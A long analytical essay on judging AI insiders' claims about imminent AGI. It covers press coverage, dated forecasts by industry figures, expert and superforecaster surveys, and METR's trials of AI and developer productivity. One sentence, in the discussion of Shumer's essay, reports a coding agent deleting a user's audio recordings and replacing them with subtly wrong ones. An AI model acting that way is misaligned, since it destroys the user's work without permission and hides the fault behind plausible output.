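Two months before those pieces, on 19 January 2025, Axios' *Coming soon* reported that a top company, "possibly OpenAI", would within weeks announce a breakthrough that would unleash "Ph.D.-level super-agents", meaning AI systems that pursue a complex goal over many steps instead of answering one question. It cited unnamed people in the American government and leading AI companies. It also reported that several OpenAI staff had been telling friends they were "both jazzed and spooked by recent progress."

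Axios reported how the staff had told their friends they felt about something they had seen. It did not say what they had seen or how it had learned of their feelings. It did warn that the AI world is full of hype, that investors have reason to inflate small advances, and that unreliable agents would flop. As examples of what a super-agent might do, it listed designing, testing and delivering new payment software, analysing an investment from thousands of sources, and planning a company retreat, including booking the dinner.

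Later coverage repeated the promise more faithfully than the warnings. Axios had mentioned that Sam Altman would brief government officials on 30 January, without saying what he would show them. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly plans to unveil "Ph.D.-level super-agents" at the end of January* reported that the briefing would feature the agents, and changed "possibly OpenAI" to OpenAI.

The day after the Axios story, Altman wrote on X that "Twitter hype is out of control again". He said that OpenAI had not built AGI and would not deploy it the next month, and that people should cut their expectations "100x". Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations*, traced the rumours partly to teasers that OpenAI employees had posted. Altman had also contributed, by posting a six-word story less than three weeks earlier: "Near the singularity; unclear which side". Meyer (2025)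 noted this post in the Fortune article *'Manipulative and disgraceful': OpenAI's critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*.

OpenAI's researchers also contradicted one another. That month Stephen McAleer wrote that he missed doing AI research "back when we didn't know how to create superintelligence", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Altman tells followers to "chill and cut expectations 100x"* (2025). Noam Brown, who had worked on the same family of models, complained of "vague AI hype" and said that plenty of research problems remained unsolved. A reporter who had spoken only to McAleer's friends would have written a different story from one who had spoken only to Brown's. (Axios did quote Brown, near the end.)

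The excitement probably had a real cause. The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen suggested that OpenAI staff were euphoric because they had watched the improvement from GPT-4o to o3, an unreleased model that was better at reasoning. In December OpenAI had announced that o3 scored just over 25% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of unpublished mathematics problems on which earlier models had scored less than 2%. But Meyer reported that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark's development and had access to many of its problems and solutions. Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on them and that Epoch kept a separate set hidden for checking.

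OpenAI released Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, on 23 January, and Deep Research at the start of February. Axios's sources were right that agents were coming within weeks but wrong about how good they would be. By OpenAI's own figures, the model behind Operator completed 38.1% of the tasks on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer work, compared with 72.4% for people. Deep Research came closest to one of the examples, the investment analysis, but neither product could have built and delivered the payment software, and neither was "a true replacement for human workers".

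Altman's denial turned out to be more reliable than his employees' excitement. Readers had good reason to give it more weight, because it is more surprising for a chief executive to play down his company's progress than for employees to be excited by it. Low expectations would have helped the product he was about to launch, but such a specific denial would have been embarrassing if it had been false.

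Altman was less restrained in Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026), published the day Astra came out. He asked people to "take our word for it" that far more capable models were coming soon. Outsiders had little other evidence, and OpenAI then shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which would have let them check his claim.

### "It happened to me first"

In February 2026 Matt Shumer, who runs a company that makes an AI writing assistant, published an essay called "Something Big Is Happening". The Free Press put its views at more than 80 million. Fortune's shortened version, *Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026), compares the moment to February 2020, when only a few people were worrying about a virus overseas. Shumer says that people in the industry are describing what has already happened in their own jobs, not making predictions. He says he tells an AI model what app he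 wants, leaves his computer for four hours and comes back to find the work done. When he tests the app, he writes, "it's usually perfect."

Shumer builds on other companies' models. He says that a few hundred researchers at a handful of companies are shaping the future and that he has almost no influence over it. He is close to being a heavy customer, one step away from the people who train and measure the models. People in that position should be very confident, according to the certainty trough. He also has a clear stake, since he sells an AI product and invites readers to follow him on X for advice on which model to use.

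Shumer's essay is still better testimony than "jazzed and spooked" because he describes what he saw, names the models he recommends (GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6) and tells readers to try them for $20 a month. Some people who had tried similar tools partly agreed with him. Marcus, in *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views*, calls the essay "weaponized hype" but concedes something had changed. He quotes a skilled programmer who says the newest systems can take a description and produce the right answer "sometimes!" He also cites the journalist Kelsey Piper, who found the coding tool Claude Code perfect at times and maddening at others. It once deleted her app's recordings of English speech sounds and replaced them with subtly wrong ones.

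Marcus also complains that Shumer offers no data on how often the apps work. Shumer's essay cites measurements of how long a task AI can complete, made by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, but leaves out that METR's standard is success half the time and that the tasks are mostly about software. Marcus recalls that Shumer once made large claims about his own model that others could not replicate. A friend of Marcus's asks why Shumer thanked three people for reviewing his drafts if AI could do the job.

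In *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, Pavón observes that Shumer's evidence is almost entirely personal and that his comparison with Covid fails, because a virus spreads whatever institutions do, while AI reaches workplaces through procurement, regulation and liability rules. In *Something big is happening in AI*, Chilson and Frazier (2026) accept that AI can do long, complex tasks at record speed but reject nearly everything Shumer concludes from it.

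Shumer makes predictions, though he says he doesn't, and the date for one of them has passed. He writes that if AI "even kind of works" on a task today, readers can be almost certain that it will do the task nearly perfectly in six months. This held for some kinds of task but failed for the kind his readers are paid to do. Seven months after he wrote, OpenAI's new flagship had near-perfect scores on several benchmarks but scored only 59.3% on the professional tasks of Agents' Last Exam.

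### Alarm in November 2026

In November 2026 Mother Jones examined a wave of alarm among people who work on AI safety, beginning with three named speakers. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, wrote that the intelligence explosion (a runaway process in which AI systems build ever better AI systems) seemed to be happening in 2027 after all, and that he was "scared, sad, and angry". Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board speaking for himself, saw "a reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills a very large number of people, or of someone overthrowing the government. Ajeya Cotra of METR said that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year.

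Mother Jones then gave its readers context that stories based on insiders often omit. The field is small and close-knit, and Cotra and Christiano are married to each other. Most people in it expect such extreme risks in a few years rather than a few months. The most influential new evidence was METR's finding that AI development at Anthropic was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, but Anthropic had redacted the most important data. OpenAI had published richer data about itself and found only a small speed-up on a similar measure. METR had also disclosed that Anthropic offered one of the report's co-authors a job during the project, and that the co-author declined. Mother Jones also disclosed that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

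With these facts, a reader can judge how much to discount the alarm. Three frightened people who know each other and have read the same report provide some evidence, but far less than three independent witnesses would. Cotra herself agreed that the debate most urgently needed more and better evidence.

Some of these statements would be easier to refute than others. By May 2027, people will know whether the disaster Christiano described has happened, but its absence won't prove him wrong, because "a reasonable chance" might mean 5% or 30%. Kokotajlo named a year without hedging, but to check his prediction, people will need to agree on what an intelligence explosion looks like from outside.

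### What Read and Marcus object to

Read's main complaint, in the Columbia Journalism Review interview *Q&A* (2025), is that AGI has no accepted definition with a measurable component, so "AGI is coming" tells readers nothing precise. He thinks journalists should keep some distance from the industry, and that they become part of it when they ask whether people are feeling the AGI. In his newsletter he adds that the phrase reduces a long, uneven process to a single moment that everyone can only wait for anxiously. He has also heard insiders whisper for years that the moment is close, and no longer thinks they have much credibility about dates.

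He uses AI to clean up transcripts and says it has become much more reliable since 2022. He advises reporters to describe what it does to jobs, politics and culture without calling it AGI. That would have improved Klein's introduction. The advice works less well when the label is the news, as it was when Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era. A reporter can hardly leave the term out of that story, but can say which definition the speaker meant, or that he didn't give one.

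Read also argues that reporters who present AGI as imminent help AI companies raise money. They may well, but a true report can help a company raise money as easily as a false one, so this is a reason to check the claim more carefully rather than to disbelieve it. Part of his argument no longer applies, because OpenAI's contract with Microsoft gave it something to gain from declaring AGI in 2025 but has since stopped doing so.

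Marcus, in *Hype, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, the podcasters who love him*, is angrier and more specific. He says that interviewers let Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, give new dates for powerful AI without asking about the date he gave in 2023, which would have taken one question. He adds that when Amodei said AI would soon write nearly all code, reporters could easily have checked Anthropic's job listings, which were full of openings for software engineers. The listings are weaker evidence than Marcus thinks, since a company might let AI write the code and still need engineers to decide what to write and check the result. But they would have given reporters a good follow-up question.

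He also objects that Roose apparently consulted no sceptics, and lists 18 people the New York Times rarely mentions, including himself. Some of them, such as Safiya Noble and Kate Crawford, are best known for work on the harms of existing technology and may have no view on when AGI will arrive. A reporter who wants to test a predicted date needs someone who has studied what AI models can do, such as Melanie Mitchell.

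His third charge concerns Casey Newton, Roose's co-host on the podcast Hard Fork, whose boyfriend works at Anthropic. Newton disclosed this and promised that it would not compromise him. A few weeks later the two hosts interviewed Amodei. Disclosure helps listeners, but a less conflicted interviewer might still have asked harder questions. METR has since gone further than disclosure, with an updated policy that would require a researcher with a job offer like the one from Anthropic to step aside.

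Marcus exempts the paper's news reporters, who he says do excellent work, and blames its opinion side.

### The climate analogy, and preparing early

Shakeel Hashim argues in *The media reckons with AGI* that journalists should listen to insiders. In 1988 the NASA scientist James Hansen told the US Senate that man-made climate change was already under way. For decades afterwards, Hashim writes, journalists balanced scientists against doubters, and the public took the problem less seriously than it should have. He fears the press will make the same mistake with AGI. People at AI companies sincerely expect to build it soon, he says, and reporters who dismiss this as marketing mislead their readers. He concedes that the insiders could be wrong, as others have been. Hashim edits Transformer, a publication about AI, and is grants director at Tarbell, which funds the kind of reporting he is calling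 for.

The comparison is right about timing. In 1988 reporters had to decide how seriously to take Hansen before scientists agreed as widely as they do now, and waiting for certainty did harm. But Hansen's evidence was public. Weather stations around the world had recorded the temperatures, other scientists could check his analysis, and he published projections that anyone could later compare with measured temperatures. An AI researcher who is "jazzed and spooked" offers nothing similar, and much of the evidence behind METR's report is still confidential.

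The financial incentives in Hansen's case were also the opposite of those in AI. Hansen worked for the government and had no product to sell, while the companies with the most at stake wanted people to doubt him. In AI, the companies with the most at stake employ many of the people who say that AGI is near. Hinton and Bengio are closer to Hansen's position, and Hashim cites them, but he can't yet appeal to a scientific consensus. Marcus cites another result from the 2025 survey of AI researchers, in which more than 84% of respondents said that neural networks alone would not be enough for AGI.

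Hashim's analogy therefore supports covering the possibility of AGI seriously. It doesn't support treating insiders' dates as though they were temperature records.

Roose's argument for preparing early does not need the insiders to be right. Much of what people propose as preparation, he says, would be sensible anyway, such as modernising energy infrastructure, strengthening cybersecurity and teaching people to use AI. Suppose that preparing costs C, and that it would save a loss of L if AGI came. Then preparing is worthwhile if

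p > C / L

where p is the probability that AGI comes in time for the preparation to matter. If the loss is 20 times the cost, a 5% chance is enough. Someone who already puts the chance at 20% should prepare, and would do exactly the same after a party full of enthusiasts had raised it to 27%. So the better this argument is, the less it matters what Roose heard at parties.

Preparation has drawbacks besides expense, however. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that talk of a race to AGI gives governments an excuse to do nothing about the effects of existing AI. The strength of Roose's argument therefore depends on what governments would do in response to it. Safer power grids would be useful in any case, but subsidies for the companies that issued the warning might not be.

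### Whose voices readers hear

J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen of Oxford University measured the industry's share of AI coverage in *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018). They examined 760 articles that six British news outlets published in the first eight months of that year. Nearly 60% of the articles were about industry products, announcements or initiatives. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities and six times as many as from government. About 12% of the articles mentioned Elon Musk.

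The percentages date from four years before ChatGPT, so they don't measure coverage today, but they do show that the habit is older than the phrase "feeling the AGI". They can't show whether the coverage was wrong, because companies make most AI products and reporters need sources to write about them.

Two of the stories above have a similar balance of sources. Axios's article on super-agents quotes Mark Zuckerberg, an OpenAI policy document, an OpenAI researcher and an unnamed "AI insider". The only outsiders it quotes are two political figures, Jake Sullivan and Steve Bannon, and it quotes nobody from a university. The Mother Jones article is much more critical, but everyone it names and quotes belongs to an AI company or to a non-profit that works on AI safety. Two articles are too few to generalize from, but the Mother Jones article shows that a reporter can question insiders sharply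 without quoting anyone outside their circle.

### What to tell readers about a source

Reporters often have to withhold insiders' names because a company may fire an employee for talking. They can still say what the person does. People who train models, sell them or build apps on them all "work in AI", but only those who train them are likely to know why an unreleased model improved. Reporters can also say whether the source owns shares, is looking for investors or wants to change a law. Klein's listeners could judge Buchanan better once they knew he was trying to persuade people.

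It is even more important to separate what the source saw from what the source heard or felt, and to ask what would change the source's mind. That question is easy to ask, and if the source refuses to answer it, the refusal is worth printing.

Here is an invented version of the sentence about jazzed and spooked staff. "An OpenAI engineer who owns shares in the company has used the unreleased agent every day for two weeks. She says it booked the trip she asked for in six out of ten attempts. She expects customers to let it work unsupervised by December, and says she will be wrong if they still check every booking then." This version doesn't name her, and in December anyone who uses the product could find out whether she was right.

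## How insiders' forecasts have turned out

Insiders have sometimes attached dates to their forecasts, though rarely as clearly as the invented engineer did with her bookings, and several of those dates have passed. Scoring a forecast requires its exact wording and deadline. It also requires knowing what people outside the companies expected, because an insider who is often wrong may still be more accurate than outsiders.

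### An hour's conversation

In August 2023, Dwarkesh Patel asked Anthropic's Dario Amodei on the Dwarkesh Podcast when AI would reach "something kind of human level". Amodei said it depended on the threshold. He thought a model that seemed "basically like a generally well educated human" after an hour or so of conversation could arrive in two or three years, or between August 2025 and August 2026.

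Marcus counts this as a failed prediction of AGI. He quotes much of the answer but stops just before Amodei says that such a model might not be able to take over most AI research or seriously change the economy, and that those thresholds might come "at various times after that". Patel took Amodei to mean a Turing test (in which a judge talks to a machine and tries to tell whether it is a person) and asked why a system that passed one couldn't replace workers. Amodei answered that AI research needs something good enough to speed up the thousand best experts, and that companies take a long time to fit a new tool into their work. Marcus was also early, writing in March 2025, five months before even the shorter deadline.

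Amodei's forecast was probably right as worded, at least for typed conversation. By August 2026, anyone could spend an hour asking a model about contract law or the French Revolution and get answers that most graduates would be pleased to have given. Someone looking for the model's weaknesses might still have found them, and Amodei didn't specify who would judge the conversation or what would count as passing. He also said only that it "could" happen, so he would hardly have been refuted if it hadn't.

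Marcus would have had a better case if he had cited a forecast Amodei made a few minutes earlier. Amodei listed several larger thresholds, including AI taking over research from humans and AI doing "what the average human does" in the economy, and said he suspected they would all come "within a few years". More than three years later, neither of these has happened, but "a few years" is too vague to say definitively that he was wrong.

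Amodei also warned that AI might enable large-scale biological attacks in two or three years, and said the chance "could be 50-50". A single 50-50 forecast is almost useless as a test, because it gives both outcomes the same probability.

When Patel interviewed him again in 2026, Amodei said the underlying technology had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two". That is a wide margin for a forecast of two or three years. He added that he wasn't sure he would have predicted the specific direction code took.

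### Who writes the code

In March 2025, at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, he predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within twelve, although programmers would still decide what to build and how to design it. His deadlines were therefore September 2025 and March 2026. He didn't say whose code he meant. If he meant all the code in the world, he was plainly wrong, so the test most favorable to him is the code written at his own company.

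Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude, its AI model, wrote over 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The share was probably below 90%, since Anthropic would presumably have reported reaching that level. So fourteen months after Amodei's forecast, the people with the best access to Claude had probably not reached the 90% he expected within six months. Yet in October 2025 he had said on stage with Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, that the forecast was already true inside Anthropic. His claim and the reported figure can both be right only if he was measuring the share differently.

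Google, which also builds frontier models, reported lower shares of AI-generated code. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, and in April 2025 that the share was well over 30%. In February 2026, a month before Amodei's second deadline, the finance chief of Google's parent company put the share at about half.

All these figures come from the companies themselves, and the share of code that AI writes doesn't measure the share of work it does. Suppose a team's engineers write 100 lines a day, then start using an AI model that adds 400 lines a day of tests and small tools nobody would have bothered to write before. AI now writes 80% of the team's code, but the engineers still write as much as they did before.

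Amodei was too early, but his critics were not much closer. Marcus called his claims about coding "outright fanciful" and pointed out that even Pac-Man was hard to get right with the tools of the time. He also said that people would still have to debug and maintain the software, and he has been largely right about that. But anyone who dismissed the forecast entirely in March 2025 would have been badly surprised by what happened at Anthropic over the next year.

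### Clearer misses

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and founded the AI company xAI, said in April 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla had none that year, and started a small paid service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car. In April 2024 Musk said AI would probably be smarter than the smartest human within two years. That deadline passed five months before Greg Brockman made his much weaker claim at the Astra briefing. Marcus says Musk has pushed back his dates every year for a decade.

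Geoffrey Hinton, then working part-time at Google, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Hospitals still train and employ radiologists, and Hinton has since said he spoke too broadly. AI did get good at reading many kinds of scan, but radiologists also talk to other doctors, carry out procedures and take responsibility for the result.

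### What outsiders expected

People outside the companies have made errors in the other direction, and these are better documented because some of those people entered a forecasting tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, finishing a month before ChatGPT came out. According to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the 169 participants were either experts in subjects such as AI, climate change and pandemics, or superforecasters, who are people with proven records of accurate prediction. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* explains that they worked through four stages, with incentives to be accurate and to write arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

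By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Four of them were about AI models' performance on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects), QuALITY (questions about long passages of text) and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened:

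| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups thought that all four outcomes were unlikely, but the experts gave them higher probabilities. That might be because the experts knew more about AI, or because experts tend to be optimistic about technology. Their answers to the climate questions suggest that optimism was at least part of the reason. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, almost twice the superforecasters' figure, and the true amount was 0.01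 million. The experts were further off on both of these questions, but over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate.

Individual members of both groups failed to beat a simple program that extended the existing trend. The median forecast, though much more accurate than most individuals' forecasts, did not beat it either. The Institute explains that many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or rare events that didn't happen, which made them easier for the program to predict than AI questions alone would have been. Still, when an insider correctly predicts next year's benchmark scores, it is worth checking whether extending the trend in earlier scores would have given the same answer. Amodei used a fairly similar method in 2023, when he expected the companies to keep making their models bigger and the models to keep getting better.

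One question still open is whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%, roughly what each group gave to the Olympiad gold. The early results give little guidance on whose later forecasts to trust, because the Institute found almost no correlation between people's short-run accuracy and their views on long-term risks.

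### What researchers say when asked

The Institute now runs a standing panel of experts. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that most of its forecasts "fall far short" of what the leaders of AI companies say about imminent superintelligence. The experts also disagree widely. A quarter of them gave a likelihood of 81% that by 2040 AI will help solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems (famous unsolved problems in mathematics, each with a million-dollar prize), while another quarter gave only 30%, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

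In April and May 2026 the Institute asked the panel about AGI, which it defined as AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. According to its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If AGI arrived by then, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

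In another 2026 report, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the Institute said that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. If the experts underestimated benchmark progress in 2022 and still do, an outsider should probably adjust the experts' benchmark forecasts upwards. It is less clear how to adjust the 2050 date for AGI, because AGI may require an ability that the benchmarks don't measure.

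AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the fourth in a series of surveys that began in 2016. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian outlet Portfolio, the organisers emailed 19,874 people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after the organisers removed people they had invited by mistake. AI Impacts published the results in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024, before Operator or Deep Research existed, so the results don't show what researchers thought after Astra.

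The survey asked for the year by which there would be a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help. The combined answer was 2042. It also asked when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people, and the answer was 2098. The gap is odd because occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can also do every occupation. The survey's organisers say they don't know why the gap is so large. The date given for "when experts expect AGI" can therefore differ by 56 years depending on which answer is quoted.

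The first of the two dates has moved earlier with each survey, from 2061 in 2016 to 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. People who make full use of the evidence should be as likely to revise a forecast one way as the other, so repeated revisions in the same direction suggest that the earlier forecasts were too late. But there have been only three revisions, and all three would be earlier by chance one time in eight. Some narrower forecasts were certainly too late. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported the first survey, researchers expected AI to write good high-school essays by 2026, but teachers were complaining about essays written by ChatGPT by the end of 2022.

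Most of the people invited didn't answer, and those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject. In *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, says the survey's method is substantially stronger than is typical for surveys of AI researchers, and points to a larger survey with a response rate of 4%. She is probably right, but the surveys she compares it with are weak.

In the survey Barfield cited, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked 475 respondents how likely "scaling up current approaches" was to produce AGI. Their doubts were about that method and didn't include a date. Those doubts will be hard to judge against events because the companies keep changing their methods. If a company builds AGI in 2030 from a large language model with three new kinds of training, both the doubters and the people who expected scaling to work could say they were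 right.

The news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about AGI in October 2026, a month after the Astra launch. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% thought AGI already existed, defined as AI that matches a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks, including ones outside its training. Another 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five. But 52.4% said it would take a fundamental breakthrough. These figures total more than 100%, so at least 18% of respondents must think both that AGI needs a breakthrough and that it is here or no more than five years away. Researchers can therefore doubt present methods without expecting a long wait. The sample is small and the respondents may not be typical, so the poll is a poor guide to how many researchers hold each view.

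### Do company staff answer differently?

We can't learn much about insiders from these surveys. The organisers of the AI Impacts survey think it probably under-represents people at frontier AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues it sampled from. The survey's forecast of 2042 and an executive's forecast of 2027 come from different groups of people and probably use different definitions.

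*Group Differences in AI Predictions* (AI Impacts, 2015) compared published predictions and found that people working specifically on AGI expected human-level AI earlier than other AI researchers did. The difference was about five years between the most optimistic members of each group and about sixty between the least optimistic. Like many insiders, the AGI group had chosen to work on AGI, though most were not employees of today's companies, some of which didn't exist yet.

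The Institute's panel includes people from industry, and its results suggest the opposite. *Introducing LEAP*, which announced the panel, reported no systematic differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy professionals. Some of these industry professionals may have little to do with frontier AI development, and people who volunteer for years of forecasting may be more cautious than their colleagues. But if ordinary industry staff forecast much as academics do, the leaders' forecasts can't simply reflect what everyone in the industry sees.

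Where insiders do give earlier dates, self-selection could explain a lot of the gap. Suppose that researchers' dates for AGI follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ years, and that the companies hire a fifth of the field. If r is the correlation between expecting AGI soon and ending up at a company, the new employees' average date will be earlier than the whole field's by

r × 1.4 × σ

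years, where 1.4 is how many standard deviations the top fifth of a bell curve lies above the average. If σ is 15 and the companies hire exactly the people who expect AGI soonest, r is 1 and the gap is 21 years. With a more realistic r of 0.5, it is still more than ten. (I.e. both values are invented, but neither is extravagant.) All of this gap exists on the employees' first morning, before anyone has shown them an unreleased model.

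To find out how working inside an AI company affects forecasts, someone would have to ask researchers when they expect artificial general intelligence, once before they join a company and again a year later. The survey would also have to include, both times, similar researchers who stay at universities. If the new employees' forecasts moved earlier by more than the university researchers' did, the new employees would have learned something inside the company or been influenced by their colleagues' views.

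### Scores, products, jobs and dates

Insiders' advantage is probably largest for claims about products that already exist in some form. They are often right about the direction of progress but tend to underestimate how long a product will take to work reliably, as Amodei did with code and Axios's sources did with super-agents. On benchmark scores, people who expected fast progress have been more accurate than those who didn't, but an outsider could have made much the same forecasts from public trends.

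Insiders have less of an advantage in forecasting economic effects, because these depend on hospitals, regulators and customers, and people who train models have no special knowledge of them. Amodei explained this in 2023 when he talked about the "mysterious frictions" that appear whenever a company tries to use a chatbot, but knowing that these frictions exist isn't enough to predict how many years they will last.

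Dates for AGI, or for the steps just before it, are the hardest to score, partly because forecasters keep changing them. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, led by Daniel Kokotajlo, an outsider who used to work at OpenAI, published a scenario called AI 2027. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns* reports that at the end of that year the group moved its dates later. Kokotajlo then gave a date of "around 2030" and said the group's forecasts had been later than 2027 even when it published the scenario. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved the dates earlier again. Kokotajlo's median date for AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers went from late 2029 to mid-2028.

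METR published its report on Anthropic in November. Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. In August, Kokotajlo had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at only 50%. METR's estimate of a doubled pace was rough, and METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. The forecasters also warned that they might have made modelling errors because they had worked in a hurry.

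Forecasters should revise their forecasts when the evidence changes, and this group has at least moved in both directions. But a forecast that can go from 2027 to 2030 and back in under two years is too unstable for anyone to plan around the exact year. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who has seen the redacted data that the forecasters haven't, was more cautious about the same report. Mother Jones reported that he agreed AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was "hard to say exactly how much".

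People also remember forecasts selectively. In 2023, Patel introduced Amodei as one of the very few people who had seen for years that making models bigger would work. Amodei deserves credit for that, but people who were equally confident about something that failed are rarely invited onto podcasts. If 200 people each pick a year from 2024 to 2043 at random, about ten will be right by chance, and interviewers will seek out those ten. Amodei told Patel that he had been wrong about most things, and that getting 10% of them right puts you well ahead of many people.

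Critics are also selective about which forecasts they discuss, because a famous person's worst ones make the most interesting articles. So nobody can use the cases of Amodei, Musk and Hinton to work out how often insiders' forecasts are correct. The tournament's organisers avoided this problem by writing their questions in advance and scoring every answer. An AI company could ask its own researchers the same kind of questions and publish all the answers when the forecast dates arrive.

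## Felt progress compared with measured progress

People who use AI every day also estimate how much it helps them at work, which is a more modest judgement than predicting when AGI will arrive. They ought to be good at this, since they are assessing their own recent work. Much of the mood inside AI companies also depends on these estimates. An engineer who thinks she works four times as fast as she did last year will naturally expect the next model soon.

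### Sixteen developers and 246 tasks

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Joel Becker and colleagues at METR tested this judgement with a randomised trial. They recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed real tasks from those projects, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI built in, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 246 tasks in total, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

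Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%. Afterward, they believed AI had saved them 20%, but they had taken 19% longer on tasks where METR allowed AI than on tasks where it didn't. Experts' predictions were even less accurate than the developers', with economists predicting a 39% cut and machine-learning researchers a 38% cut.

If the developers had chosen when to use AI, they might have used it mainly on the hardest or easiest tasks, and nobody could have separated its effect from that of task difficulty. Random assignment solves this problem, but the sample was only 16 people, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 2% slower to 39% slower. The developers' mistake is better established than the slowdown, because even if AI slowed them by only 2%, they were wrong to think it had saved them a fifth of their time.

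The trial provides little evidence about programmers who are new to a project, who probably have more to gain from a tool that can explain the code to them. It also measured time rather than effort. A developer who rests while the AI works may finish later but less tired, and Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* suggests, not very seriously, that making programmers feel good might be worth a 19% loss of productivity. METR considered 20 features of the setting that might explain the slowdown, such as the projects' size and high quality standards, and concluded that the experiment's design was unlikely to be the main cause.

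The developers could easily have misjudged so badly how much time AI saved them, because none of them did the same task twice. They had to compare the time they spent with how long they imagined the task would have taken without AI. Insiders have the same difficulty on a larger scale, because nobody at Anthropic can observe how the company would have progressed without AI.

METR measured the slowdown with AI tools from early 2025. It began a larger trial that summer, and by its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) about 40 developers had completed around 300 tasks. The estimates METR published in February 2026 suggested a speedup instead. Developers who had returned from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took about 4% less, although neither result ruled out no effect. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, calls the returning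 developers' estimate "essentially unchanged", apparently misreading 18% less time as 18% slower. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) accordingly describes the new data as being about how AI accelerates developers.

Even these estimates are probably too low. By then METR was struggling to find developers who would work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without it. Those are presumably the tasks on which AI helps most. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which may have changed who applied, and developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken. METR thought AI was probably helping developers more than it had a year earlier, but considered its data very weak evidence of how much.

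When people turn down paid work rather than give up AI, their refusal is good evidence that they like using it, and more convincing than praise. It doesn't reliably show that AI makes them faster, because the first trial showed that people can like working with AI while it slows them down.

### More code, and what came of it

Most companies don't run randomised trials, so they count what their programmers produce. A common unit is the pull request, a proposed change to a program that a colleague reviews before it becomes part of the product. *Vibe Coding* reports figures from Faros AI, a company that collects data on software teams, for 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026 individual developers were still producing more with AI, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than output.

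A developer on one of these teams may be right that she writes code faster, unlike the people in METR's trial, who misjudged their own work. But she doesn't see all the effort the code requires, because someone else has to review it and a third person gets called when it fails.

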